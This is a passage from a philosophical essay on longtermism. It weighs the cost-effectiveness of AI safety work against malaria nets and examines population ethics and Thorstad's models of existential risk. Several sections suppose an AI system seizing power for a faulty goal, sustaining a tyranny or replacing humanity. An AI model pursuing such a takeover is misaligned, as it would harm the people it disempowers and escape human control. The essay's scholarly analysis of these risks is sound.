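The benefit to future people is 1.25 million times as large. A much smaller future shrinks it in proportion:

| Future lives | For example, at 10 billion per century | Future lives saved | Compared with 8,000 present lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | One century | 10,000 | About the same |
| 10¹² | 10,000 years | 1 million | 125 times |
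| 10¹⁴ | 1 million years | 100 million | 12,500 times |
| 10¹⁶ | 100 million years | 10 billion | 1.25 million times |

Even if the future held only 10¹² people, ten thousand times fewer than 10¹⁶, it would therefore still account for over 99% of the benefit. Someone who gave each future life a thousandth of the weight of a present one would still find the future more important if it held 10¹⁴ people, but not if it held 10¹².

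Saving a life means something different in the two calculations. A living person who escapes extinction gets to live out the rest of their life, which Bostrom put at 40 years on average. A future person gains a whole life, but if they had never existed, there would have been nobody to miss it.

Estimates of the number of future lives also have to allow for later disasters. If humanity survives AI but has only a one in ten thousand chance of avoiding some other early end, an expected 10¹⁶ future lives falls to about 10¹². This is one reason to doubt the largest estimates, even if the galaxy could hold a great many people.

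### Against malaria nets

The size of the future supports the case only if we can affect it. Most actions have no predictable effect in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, which tend to last for a very long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest case, since humans would almost certainly not evolve again. Rule by a superintelligent AI could be another, because the AI could copy itself, watch everyone and never age. If the world may soon enter one of several such states, making a better one slightly more likely could matter for as long as that state lasts.

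They then estimate what $100 can do. For the near future, their benchmark is malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe this century as bad as extinction, well below the 1–10% they take from expert surveys. They also assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes:

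- 0.1% × 1% = 1 in 100,000, the cut in risk from $1 billion
- 1 in 100,000 ÷ 10 million = 1 in a trillion, the cut from each $100

Multiplying this by the number of future people gives the bottom row below. The other rows come from similar calculations for asteroids and pandemics.

| Lives saved per $100 | If the future holds 10²⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
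| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

If the expected number of future lives is 10¹⁴, AI safety work is the only one of the three that saves more lives per dollar than malaria nets. It also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit Earth and what it costs to look for them, but Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures.

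On the same guesses, if every AI catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive today, and only they counted, $100 would save 0.008 lives. That works out at $12,500 per life, about three times the cost of saving someone with malaria nets. (Lifland got $375 by assuming a much higher risk and more effective spending.) AI safety becomes as cost-effective as nets once the total at stake reaches 25 billion people. At 10 billion births per century, the 17 billion who aren't yet alive would be born within two centuries. A donor who accepts these guesses can therefore think AI safety is as cost-effective as nets without believing in a galactic civilisation, or even in a very long future.

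The guesses themselves are easier to attack. Greaves and MacAskill consider a sceptic who expects only 10¹⁴ future people, puts the AI risk at 0.001%, and thinks $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of it. On those numbers AI safety saves 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than malaria nets do, but they call this combination unreasonable. The nets would still win if $1 billion removed 0.02% of the same risk, a much less extreme guess, because AI safety would then save 0.02 lives per $100. Few people who have studied AI risk think both the danger and the benefit of the work are this small, but the position isn't absurd. If the sceptic expected 10²⁴ future people instead, AI safety would win by a factor of billions, but that expectation relies on tiny chances of enormous futures.

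Greaves and MacAskill also reply to critics who think no current project works. They argue that society could pay for research into better projects, or keep money in a fund until a good one appears. To reject this, a critic has to be nearly certain that nothing worth funding will ever appear. This reply is a good defence of longtermism in general, but it doesn't support spending on AI risk now.

These sums apply to the next dollar spent, so they also don't show how much society should spend in total. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument depends on how little the world spends on these risks. They aren't sure it would hold if the best long-term projects already received a tenth of the world's income. Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument establishes only a "minimal" longtermism, which says that donors, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should put much more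 into reducing a few technological risks. Under this view, the far future might be irrelevant to most other decisions, and spending 2% of world income on these risks might be enough.

### The best outcome and the right choice

The argument so far has been about which outcomes are best, and Greaves and MacAskill call its claim *axiological* strong longtermism, after axiology, the study of value. *Deontic* strong longtermism is the claim that we ought to choose the options that are best for the far future. Many people think morality sometimes lets us choose a worse outcome, for example to save our own child, and sometimes forbids us to bring about the best one, for example if we would have to torture somebody to do it.

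Greaves and MacAskill try to derive a duty from claims about value without denying any of this. They argue that we ought to choose one of the best options when a great deal is at stake, the personal sacrifice is fairly small, and no serious moral prohibition applies. Even people who think lying is wrong usually accept a lie that saves a friend's life. In wartime, people accept that they must give up luxuries and sometimes take serious risks. A donor who has already decided to give away $10,000 loses nothing and breaks no moral rule by choosing AI safety over another charity.

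Some philosophers reply that tiny benefits to many people don't create a duty that outweighs a large benefit to one person. In the worked example, each possible future person's chance of existing rises by only one in a million, while a child with malaria may need treatment today. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War would also have made only a tiny difference to any particular person, yet may have had a duty to fight. They admit in a footnote that their examples don't involve giving up the chance to save many identified people. This limitation matters less for malaria nets, since nobody knows in advance which child a net will save, than for a hospital that has to turn away patients to pay for AI research.

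They also deny that their view would justify atrocities for the sake of the long term. They argue that prohibitions on killing may be close to absolute, and that there is almost always another way to get a similar benefit. For example, France could have become a democracy without the guillotine. They don't settle how much a society must give up for future generations, but they claim that rich countries are far from the limit.

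### Why AI usually comes first

Part of the answer is that many longtermists think AI is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. Ord's 10% estimate for AI is about three times his estimate for engineered pandemics. His estimate for natural pandemics is 1 in 10,000 (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*). *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes Ord's warning that such numbers show only the right order of magnitude. If so, the risks from AI and engineered pandemics are quite close, and both are far greater than any natural risk.

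Counting the far future also changes how risks compare. 80,000 Hours contrasts a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is only about 1% worse for people alive today, but vastly worse for the far future because it leaves nobody to rebuild. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out nuclear war with current arsenals to human extinction, though he expects the arsenals to grow.

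Shulman and Thornley used risks of 5% for nuclear war and 10% for AI, which make nuclear war roughly half as serious as AI for people alive today. But suppose, purely for illustration, that humanity recovered from 49 out of 50 such wars and never from an AI catastrophe. AI would then be a hundred times as serious as nuclear war for the far future. Climate change also ranks lower, for a similar reason. Ord thinks its existential risk has fallen because the world has moved away from the worst emissions path and scientists now consider extreme warming less likely.

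Longtermists have also considered AI neglected. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while climate change receives $6–10 billion a year from philanthropists alone. It has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, originally because of unaligned AI. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) widened the coverage to other dangers from AI, and the list now includes dictators who use AI to concentrate power.

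The danger of AI-backed dictators adds something to the far-future case that asteroids don't. An asteroid can only end the future, so preventing one does good for later generations only if it is good that they exist. An AI-backed tyranny might instead govern a huge population for millions of years. Greaves and MacAskill argue that on most moral views it is good to make those lives better, even if it is no loss when people are never born. The exceptions are views on which we can't compare two futures if different people would live in them. Greaves and MacAskill reject those views as implausible, but anyone who holds them couldn't compare the long-run results of almost any large change in AI policy, because it would eventually change who is born.

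## Which moral assumptions does the far-future argument need?

The calculations that favour the far future mostly assume an *impersonal view*, on which good lives add value to the world even if the people living them would otherwise never have existed. Many philosophers reject this view. The debate is part of population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of people. Every theory of population ethics has at least one consequence that most people find hard to believe, so pointing out that a rival theory has one does little to settle the debate.

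### Adding up everyone's welfare

The simplest impersonal theory is the *total view*, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare. Welfare is how well a person's whole life goes for them, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad overall. On this view, humanity's survival and the quality of future lives both matter enormously. If the future would hold 10¹⁶ people with a welfare of 1 each, extinction loses 10¹⁶ units. Making all those lives 10% better gains 10¹⁵ units, as much in expectation as cutting the risk of extinction by ten percentage points.

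The total view also leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people with superb lives, each with a welfare of 100, have a total welfare of one trillion. Two trillion people with lives barely worth living, each with a welfare of 1, have a total welfare of two trillion, so on the total view their world is better.

*Critical-level* theories avoid this by subtracting some level c from each person's welfare before adding up the total. If c is 2, the two trillion mediocre lives are worth minus two trillion. But the 10¹⁶ future people with a welfare of 1 are then worth −10¹⁶, so extinction would be a huge improvement. On a critical-level theory, a huge future raises the stakes, but it could be either good or bad. Tarsney and Thomas note another problem. If c is above zero, then for any population living in misery, there is a larger population that is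 even worse, although everyone in it has a life worth living.

### People who would never have existed

On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist regardless of the choice. If everyone alive happily decided to have no children and humanity died out a century later, nothing would have gone wrong on this view, because nobody would have lost anything. An AI system that killed everyone would still do terrible harm to eight billion people, but the generations never born would add nothing to that harm, so the case for reducing AI risk would rest entirely on the danger to people alive today.

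The standard objection is Parfit's non-identity problem. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen uses the example of Hiroko, who has an infection that will clear within a year. If she conceives now, her child will be blind, but if she waits, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes, as most people do, that blindness lowers welfare, though he notes that some philosophers deny it. Many people think Hiroko should wait. But if she doesn't, the blind child has no complaint, because that child would never have existed if she had waited.

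Large changes in AI policy raise the same problem, because they eventually change who is born. Imagine that a dictatorship uses AI to make itself permanent, and its subjects in 2300 have lives only just worth living. In a freer world other people would have existed, so none of these subjects is worse off than they would have been. On a strict person-affecting view, the dictatorship is bad for the people alive when it takes over and for hardly anyone afterwards. The strict view therefore rules out most of the shift of aim as well as the shift of reason. I think few people can believe the strict view once they see this example, and the example is the best reason to give it up.

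A more attractive view starts from the procreation asymmetry, as critics and defenders of the philosopher Jan Narveson call it. We have a strong reason not to create someone who would live in agony, but no comparable reason to create someone who would be happy. The total view can't explain why we lack a comparable reason to create happy people, and the strict person-affecting view can't explain our reason not to create the person in agony, since that person would otherwise not have existed.

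Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, tries to explain both the asymmetry and the non-identity problem. He argues that our reasons to give people welfare are conditional on their existing. Similarly, we should keep the promises we make, but we have no reason to make extra promises just so that we can keep them. If Hiroko is going to have a child, she has reason to have the one whose life will go better, but she has no such reason to have a child at all. Applied to AI, this would mean that the welfare of future people gives us no reason to prevent extinction, but a very strong reason to prevent a permanent tyranny if there will be people to live under it.

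*Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that this makes neutrality the best result anyone can achieve. Keeping a promise only avoids the badness of breaking it. If welfare works the same way, a wonderful life is no better than no life, and a future with a trillion wonderful lives and one wretched life would be worse than an empty universe. To avoid recommending extinction, Frick needs another reason for humanity to continue, and he offers one.

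The philosopher John Broome has also objected that treating the addition of people as neutral can lead to a contradiction. Suppose humanity could survive into a future worth 60 or one worth 70. If extinction is exactly as good as each of them, the two futures must be equally good, but the one worth 70 is better. The usual reply is that extinction can't be ranked against either future. This is consistent, but it gives a government little guidance on how to divide spending between survival and making the future better.

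### Average views in a crowded universe

On the *average view*, the value of an outcome is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Tarsney and Thomas imagine 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. On the total view, creating people is better if we create more than about 6.67 billion. On the average view it is never better, because the average would stay below 1.5 however many people we created, while raising the existing people's welfare would bring it to 2. The huge numbers in the far-future case therefore seem not to matter on the average view.

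That changes when we include everyone our choice can't affect. Suppose 10 trillion (10¹³) other beings have already lived, with an average welfare of 0. Raising the 10 billion people to 2 then gives an overall average of about 0.002, while creating 100 billion new people gives about 0.016. Creating people is better once there are more than about 6.68 billion of them, almost exactly the threshold on the total view. This background population is so large that adding people barely changes the number we divide by, so the average moves almost in step with the total. New lives raise the average if they are better than the background average, so that average acts as a critical level.

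Tarsney and Thomas prove that many other theories that don't simply add up lives, including several that give weight to equality, also behave like additive ones when the background population is large enough. They argue that the real background population is very large. Even if only mammals count, at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ have died since the dinosaurs disappeared. If each is weighted by its brain cells and lifespan, so that it counts for much less than a human, the total is still about 10¹³.

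They then ask how much welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that prevents 10¹⁷ future lives. They assume 10 billion present people with a welfare of 1, future people with a welfare of 2, a background average of 0 and a 50% risk. Their results imply these sacrifices for a cut in risk of one in a billion:

| Background population | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
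|---|---|
| None | 0.0000002% |
| 10¹³ (past mammals, heavily discounted) | 0.0004% |
| 10²⁰ (a low estimate of past vertebrates) | 2% |

The last figure is the same as on a critical-level view with c at 0.

The result depends heavily on the welfare of beings we know very little about. If the universe contains many alien civilisations whose members live better than our descendants would, humanity's future would lower the average. With 10²⁰ aliens at a welfare of 3 in the same example, the catastrophe would be enormously good on the average view. A defender of that view could reply that we should ignore everything we can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas answer that two people who follow this rule at different times can end up with an outcome that both consider worse than another they could have had. They also think the rule abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better.

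The average view has a stranger problem. People in the Andromeda galaxy who held the total view could create vast numbers of animals with bland lives and send us proof. If we held the average view, we would then have to act almost as if we held the total view too.

The theorems don't defend the far-future case against person-affecting views, because they cover only theories that ignore who the people are. The average view supports making the future better even without a background population. If 10¹⁷ people are going to exist, raising their welfare by a tenth raises the average by almost a tenth. Present people's welfare hardly affects the average unless humanity dies out soon.

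### Should later lives count for less?

Pure time discounting gives a life less weight only because it comes later. Governments also discount for other reasons, for example because money can earn a return or because people may be richer in future. The chance that humanity won't survive is a separate consideration, which estimates of the expected number of future lives already include.

At a pure rate of 1% a year, a life t years from now has a weight of 1 ÷ 1.01ᵗ:

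| Years from now | Weight |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 500 | About 1/145 |
| 1,000 | About 1/21,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1/10⁴³ |

If 100 million people are born every year forever, and their lives are discounted at 1% a year, those lives have a combined weight of 100 million ÷ 0.01, or 10 billion. The infinite future then counts for only slightly more than the people alive now, and almost all of its weight falls within the next few centuries. Settling the galaxy would add little, because the settlers would live too far in the future to carry much weight.

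So even a small discount rate, if justified, defeats the far-future case. But the same rate would have allowed a Roman in the year 26 to treat one death then as worse than 400 million deaths today. Most moral philosophers find this absurd, and I don't know of a good reply.

A better argument for caring less about distant generations appeals to relationships. Parents may favour their own children, and some philosophers think a community may similarly favour its nearer descendants over its remote ones. But this doesn't support a discount rate that compounds for ever. We owe something even to strangers, so the weight we give to remote descendants would presumably stop falling at some point. A large enough future would then outweigh the present.

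### From better outcomes to duties

Greaves and MacAskill appeal to how much is at stake to argue from what would have the best outcome to what we have a duty to do. Mogensen replies to an early version of their argument with a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Electrical equipment in a television station has fallen on Jones and is giving him painful shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Many people think the staff should free him however many viewers are watching.

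Mogensen thinks leaving Jones there would be the better outcome. If it were the worse one, the case would show nothing about duties. It would be better to spare a large group from pain slightly milder than Jones's than to spare Jones, and better still to spare a much larger group from pain slightly milder than that. If we continue in small steps, we eventually reach an enormous audience annoyed at missing the football, and sparing them would be better than sparing Jones. So a huge amount of value can be at stake without creating a duty.

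Mogensen rests his case against longtermist duties on what he thinks is the more important question, whether Hiroko has a duty to wait. She is allowed to have a blind child rather than no child, and no child rather than a sighted one, so it is unclear why she isn't allowed to have a blind child rather than a sighted one. Mogensen admits that permissions don't always combine this way. For example, you may risk your life to save a stranger instead of keeping a lunch date, and you may play video games instead of risking your life, but you may not skip the lunch to play video games. Still, he thinks anyone who says Hiroko must wait needs to explain why. If she has no duty to wait once, she has none if she faces the same choice a billion times, however much value is at stake.

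If he is right, making the lives of later generations better would be good but optional. That weakens the case for the shift of aim more than the case for survival. I'm not convinced that the example applies to governments. We give people wide freedom over whether and when to have children, even when their choice requires no sacrifice from them, and a government choosing an AI policy has no similar claim to be left alone.

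Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, objects to adding up tiny chances of benefit across many people. In his example, a philanthropist can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, who each face a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives in expectation. Curran thinks the philanthropist must still treat the patients, because each of them stands to lose their life, while the research would lower each other person's risk of death by only one in two million.

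Curran's test is whether a person may refuse to bear a smaller burden that would spare someone else a larger one. If a child is choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road, a passer-by should cross and accept a tiny risk of death. So Curran argues that people who each face only a tiny risk can't combine their claims to outweigh the claim of someone who is dying.

Mogensen says that nobody should take such a view seriously, because it would tell us to save one known patient instead of vaccinating millions. Curran partly answers this by arguing that when people's risks are independent, we can look at what will probably happen, and a vaccination campaign will almost certainly save somebody. But the risks from an AI catastrophe aren't independent, because it would kill everyone in the country or no one. Arthur can be 99.99995% sure that his donation will make no difference, so he can't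 tell the ten patients that he let them die to save fifty others.

The hardest case for Curran, which she discusses in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, is a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing everyone in a city of 10 million. A government can either protect the city or pay for one patient's expensive treatment. Nearly everyone would protect the city, which saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but Curran's principles seem to favour the patient. She replies that governments run whole programmes against natural disasters, and a programme can be expected to save lives over time even if no single project can. This works for volcanoes because there are many of them, but an AI catastrophe that kills everyone can happen only once.

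Curran's argument gives little reason to prefer the present-people case, since the 100 million people could all be alive today. It counts against small donations that barely change shared risks, whoever the victims are. It is much weaker against a treaty that cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 2.5%. Such a treaty would reduce each living person's risk of death by 2.5 percentage points, a larger benefit than most medical screening offers.

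Many people who reject this kind of adding up think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. Unlike Arthur, a company that builds a dangerous AI system creates the risk itself. The people it endangers can object that nobody may gamble with their lives for profit, or even for a cure for cancer. This objection doesn't depend on an estimate of the size of the future, and the non-identity problem doesn't arise when living people make it.

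### Valuing humanity itself

Some reasons for wanting humanity to survive don't involve counting possible lives. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks each of us to imagine living out a normal life, knowing that everyone else will die thirty days after we do. He expects that most of us would be distressed and would find that much of what we do, from cancer research to writing history, had lost its point. Much of the meaning in our lives depends on other people coming after us, so people alive today have their own reason to care about the future.

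Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake. He compares it to great works of art and wonders of nature, and thinks that valuing such things properly includes wanting them to last (Fanciullo 2024, *Why prevent human extinction?*). Scott Alexander's feeling that extinction would be "extra bad" may be something like this.

These reasons can make extinction much worse than eight billion deaths, but they don't justify astronomical estimates of the loss, because ten billion people can keep humanity going just as well as 10²⁰ can. These reasons also don't give a donor a way to compare humanity's survival with a million children's lives.

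Fanciullo rejects theories that add a separate value for humanity, because he thinks they inevitably lead to conflicts between values. For example, if humanity could survive only in permanent misery, such a theory might still count its value as humanity as a reason to keep it going. *Human extinction and conditional value* distinguishes "outright" from "conditional" versions of the theory. Under a conditional version, for instance, humanity's survival might be valuable only if people's lives are decent, which seems to me the more natural view.

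### When a larger future is worse

Suffering-focused views give much more weight to preventing misery than to creating happiness. Suppose that, of 10¹⁶ future people, 99% have a welfare of 1 and 1% have a welfare of −10. On the total view, this future is worth 9.9 × 10¹⁵ − 10¹⁵, or 8.9 × 10¹⁵. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, its value is slightly negative. If only suffering counts, each additional century makes the total worse.

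The obvious objection to suffering-focused views is that they imply it would be good if an AI system painlessly killed us all. People who hold these views can reply that killing violates people's rights, whatever its effect on total suffering. They can also point out that an AI takeover might not end suffering, since the AI systems could create huge numbers of minds that suffer. The first reply explains why the killing would be wrong, but not why extinction would be a bad outcome. In practice, suffering-focused views give people a reason to work against the worst futures, such as a tyranny that tortures people or an economy that runs on miserable digital workers, and much less reason to work for a long future as such.

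### If artificial minds replace us

An AI takeover, unlike an asteroid strike, might leave behind a civilisation of artificial minds. Thorstad mentions this as one way to deny that losing humanity would be a catastrophe, because our replacements might be wiser and more numerous than us.

On the total view, how bad an AI takeover would be depends on whether the AI minds have experiences and how good their lives are. Suppose humans would have had 10¹⁶ lives, each with a welfare of 1, and the AI civilisation has 10¹⁸, each with a welfare of 0.5. If the AI minds are conscious, their future is worth fifty times as much as ours. Even with only a 10% chance that they are conscious, it is worth five times as much in expectation, and the eight billion human deaths barely affect the sum. The takeover is as bad as extinction if the minds feel nothing, and worse if they suffer.

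The best reply compares the takeover with what humans could do if they stayed in control. They could also create artificial minds, but could first find out whether such minds are conscious and what makes their lives go well. An AI system that seized power for some faulty goal would have no particular reason to care about either question. Bostrom's superintelligence, which turned the solar system into a calculating device, would probably not have filled it with happy minds. So the total view can still condemn most takeovers, but only with these empirical claims, which the case against being killed doesn't need.

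Other views give different answers:

- On an average view, the artificial minds make up for the loss of humanity only if their lives are good enough to raise the average as much as ours would have.
- On a person-affecting view, a takeover is a loss if it kills or disempowers people alive now, and happy minds created afterwards do nothing to make up for it. AI systems that already exist would count too, if they have welfare.
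- On Frick's conditional view, the happiness of new minds gives us no reason to create them, but their misery would make a takeover worse.
- On a suffering-focused view, the number of minds matters mainly because more of them could suffer.

For anyone who values humanity itself, the answer depends on what humanity is. *'Humanity'* notes that people often talk about humanity almost as a corporate body, separate from its members, and that Frick leaves open what its survival would involve. A university survives when all its staff and students are replaced. Humanity might survive in a similar way if people gradually handed over their projects to AI minds that cared about them. It is much harder to see humanity as surviving a violent takeover, even if the machines kept our libraries.

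In the table, "yes" under the shift of aim means that the moral view allows it, not that the shift's empirical premises are true.

| Moral view | Shift of reason | Shift of aim |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Yes | Yes |
| Critical-level | Yes, but extinction is good if future lives fall below the level | Yes |
| Average | Yes for quality; for extinction, only with a large, worse-off background | Yes |
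| Strict person-affecting | No | No, beyond people alive now |
| Asymmetry or conditional reasons | Only to prevent bad futures | Yes |
| Pure discounting at 1% a year | Barely | Barely |
| No adding up of tiny chances | Not for small cuts in risk | Not for small chances of success |
| Humanity valuable in itself | Yes, without astronomical stakes | Little support |
| Suffering-focused | Yes, but not to prevent extinction | Yes, towards avoiding the worst futures |

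## Can the far future be predicted and influenced?

Someone can accept the total view, and so think that a long future full of good lives would be enormously valuable, without thinking that anyone can do much to bring it about. Saving humanity from one catastrophe achieves little in the long run if another soon follows. Most of what people do today will also have no foreseeable effect a thousand years from now.

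### If the risk never falls

Thorstad works out the first problem in *High risk, low reward* (2023), using a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and in every century humanity has the same probability, r, of dying out. Humanity survives this century with probability 1−r, this century and the next with probability (1−r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

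v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1−r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. So the project is worth

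f × r × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, so a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century whether it takes the risk from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove but less of a future to save. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century. If a project instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. If v is the value of one century, removing one point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2%, but only 0.05v when it is 20%.

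More generous assumptions don't help much if the risk stays at 20%. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5v. If each century's value stays constant but the project somehow cuts the risk by 10% in every future century too, the project is worth five-ninths of v.

In the economic model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), people who care about their descendants become more impatient as the risk of extinction rises, because long-term investments are less likely to pay off. A higher risk therefore weakens their incentive to reduce it.

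Thorstad's result weakens the far-future case but does not defeat it. With 10 billion lives per century and a constant 20% risk of extinction each century, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives, about six times the number of people now alive. A factor of six is far smaller than a factor of a million, but it can still change a decision. Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion of AI safety work would cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. That would save 500,000 lives in expectation, at $2,000 each. On their figures, malaria nets cost about $4,000 per life saved, and AI safety costs $12,500 if only present people count. A donor who accepted their guess would therefore switch from nets to AI safety after counting future people, even if the risk stayed at 20% per century.

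### A time of perils

The expected value of the future can be astronomical only if existential risk falls. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation passes through a dangerous period between inventing powerful technology and learning to control it. If humanity is in such a "time of perils" and survives it, its future could be very long.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth about 10,000v, where v is the value of one century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 0.02 × 10,000v = 200v. That is 2,000 times what the same cut is worth if the risk stays at 20% in every century.

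More generally, if the perilous period lasts N centuries and the risk afterwards is s, a cut of f in this century's risk is worth

fv[1 − (1−r)ᴺ] + fr(1−r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1−s)/s

The first part can never be more than v. The second can be huge, but it shrinks quickly as N grows, because humanity also has to survive all the other dangerous centuries. For a 10% cut when r is 20%:

| Risk per century afterwards | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
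|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 27v | 0.1v |

*High risk, low reward* compares humanity to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only the weekend, it makes sense to spend almost everything on surviving until Monday. If it lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

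Thorstad doubts that the danger will soon pass. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and later technology will be more powerful still. He considers three reasons for expecting the risk to fall anyway.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they don't explain how this would cut the risk a thousandfold. For example, a country with 5% of the world's population has only a twentieth of the world's reasons to prevent extinction, so uniting all countries would strengthen its motive by a factor of twenty at most.

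In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and the risk eventually falls towards zero. But in this model consumption causes the risk, whereas the dangers that worry people most, AI and engineered pandemics, come from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, because a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which pessimists about the risk say they don't.

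The third hope is space settlement. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century. A colony on Mars would probably not stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth.

These are good objections to expecting the risk to fall by itself, but they don't address the most important reason here, AI.

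### Could superintelligence make humanity safe?

Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils, for example if a single entity controlled civilisation and managed its risks. He sets the idea aside because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. This omission is important because many people who fear AI also think that an aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from nearly every other threat.

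Some of the danger from AI would also pass naturally. The danger is greatest when people first build systems that could overpower them. If those systems turn out to be aligned, much of the danger is over, whereas surviving one engineered pandemic does not make a society safer from the next.

For the risk to fall to something like 0.01% per century, though, the superintelligence would have to arrive within a century or two and be able to stop engineered pandemics, wars and attempts to build hostile AI systems, as well as dangers nobody has thought of yet. This might be impossible if attacking remains much easier than defending, unless the superintelligence, or a treaty it enforced, could prevent anyone from preparing an attack. The protection would also have to last. At 0.01% per century, humanity would survive for a million years on average, and no human institution has lasted even 10,000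 years. An AI system might do better, since it could make exact copies of itself and check them for errors.

The protected world would also have to be worth living in. A system that could prevent every catastrophe for a million years could also keep a tyranny in power for that long. The model counts survival as success, so it leaves out this danger.

Nobody can be confident that all of this will happen. But the far-future case doesn't need confidence. Suppose that, if humanity survives this century, there is some chance that the risk falls to 0.01% for good, and that otherwise it stays at 20%. With 10 billion lives per century and Greaves and MacAskill's guess about $1 billion of AI safety work, the results are:

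| Chance that the risk falls for good | Expected centuries gained by surviving this one | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | $2,000 |
| 1% | 105 | About $95 |
| 10% | About 1,000 | About $10 |
| 100% | 10,000 | $1 |

A 1% chance of lasting safety is enough to make AI safety about forty times as cost-effective as malaria nets. *High risk, low reward* shows what follows if the risk is constant, but anyone unsure whether it is constant has to average over the possibilities, and the safer futures account for most of that average. Putting the chance of lasting safety below 1% would take great confidence, given how little anyone knows about what superintelligence could do.

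In this model, the value of the future also depends on achieving lasting safety after this century. If the chance of lasting safety were 1%, raising it to 2% would be worth about 80v, while cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would be worth about 2v. Anyone who relies on the time of perils hypothesis should therefore care a great deal about what happens after the danger from the first powerful AI systems has passed.

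### Thorstad's "three mistakes"

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies similar reasoning to other people's published estimates, including Bostrom's claim that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. This is true only if Bostrom means the total risk over the next billion years. For even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. This seemingly tiny cut would therefore require every generation for ten million centuries to be extraordinarily careful, and people today can't control what those generations do.

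The second mistake is to ignore the other dangers humanity would still face. A 2017 estimate assumed that spending $250 billion would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. On its most favourable assumptions, each extra year of human life would cost 12.5 cents. If the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If the spending affects only this century's biological risk, it rises to $250, more than the $100 or so at which global health charities can add a year of life. The same correction applies to AI, because a successful alignment project saves the long-run future only if nothing else destroys it.

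The third is to assume that humanity will grow to fill whatever space it has. Women in most rich countries now have fewer than two children on average. In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves and colleagues, Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the world settled at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Adding the 8 billion alive today gives a total only slightly above the 25 billion at which AI safety becomes as cost-effective as malaria nets on Greaves and MacAskill's guesses.

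In another chapter, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that in standard population models, preventing extinction isn't uniquely cost-effective. Thorstad concludes from their work that a large war or famine might reduce the number of future people by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. If so, the far-future case would be much closer to ordinary concern about disasters.

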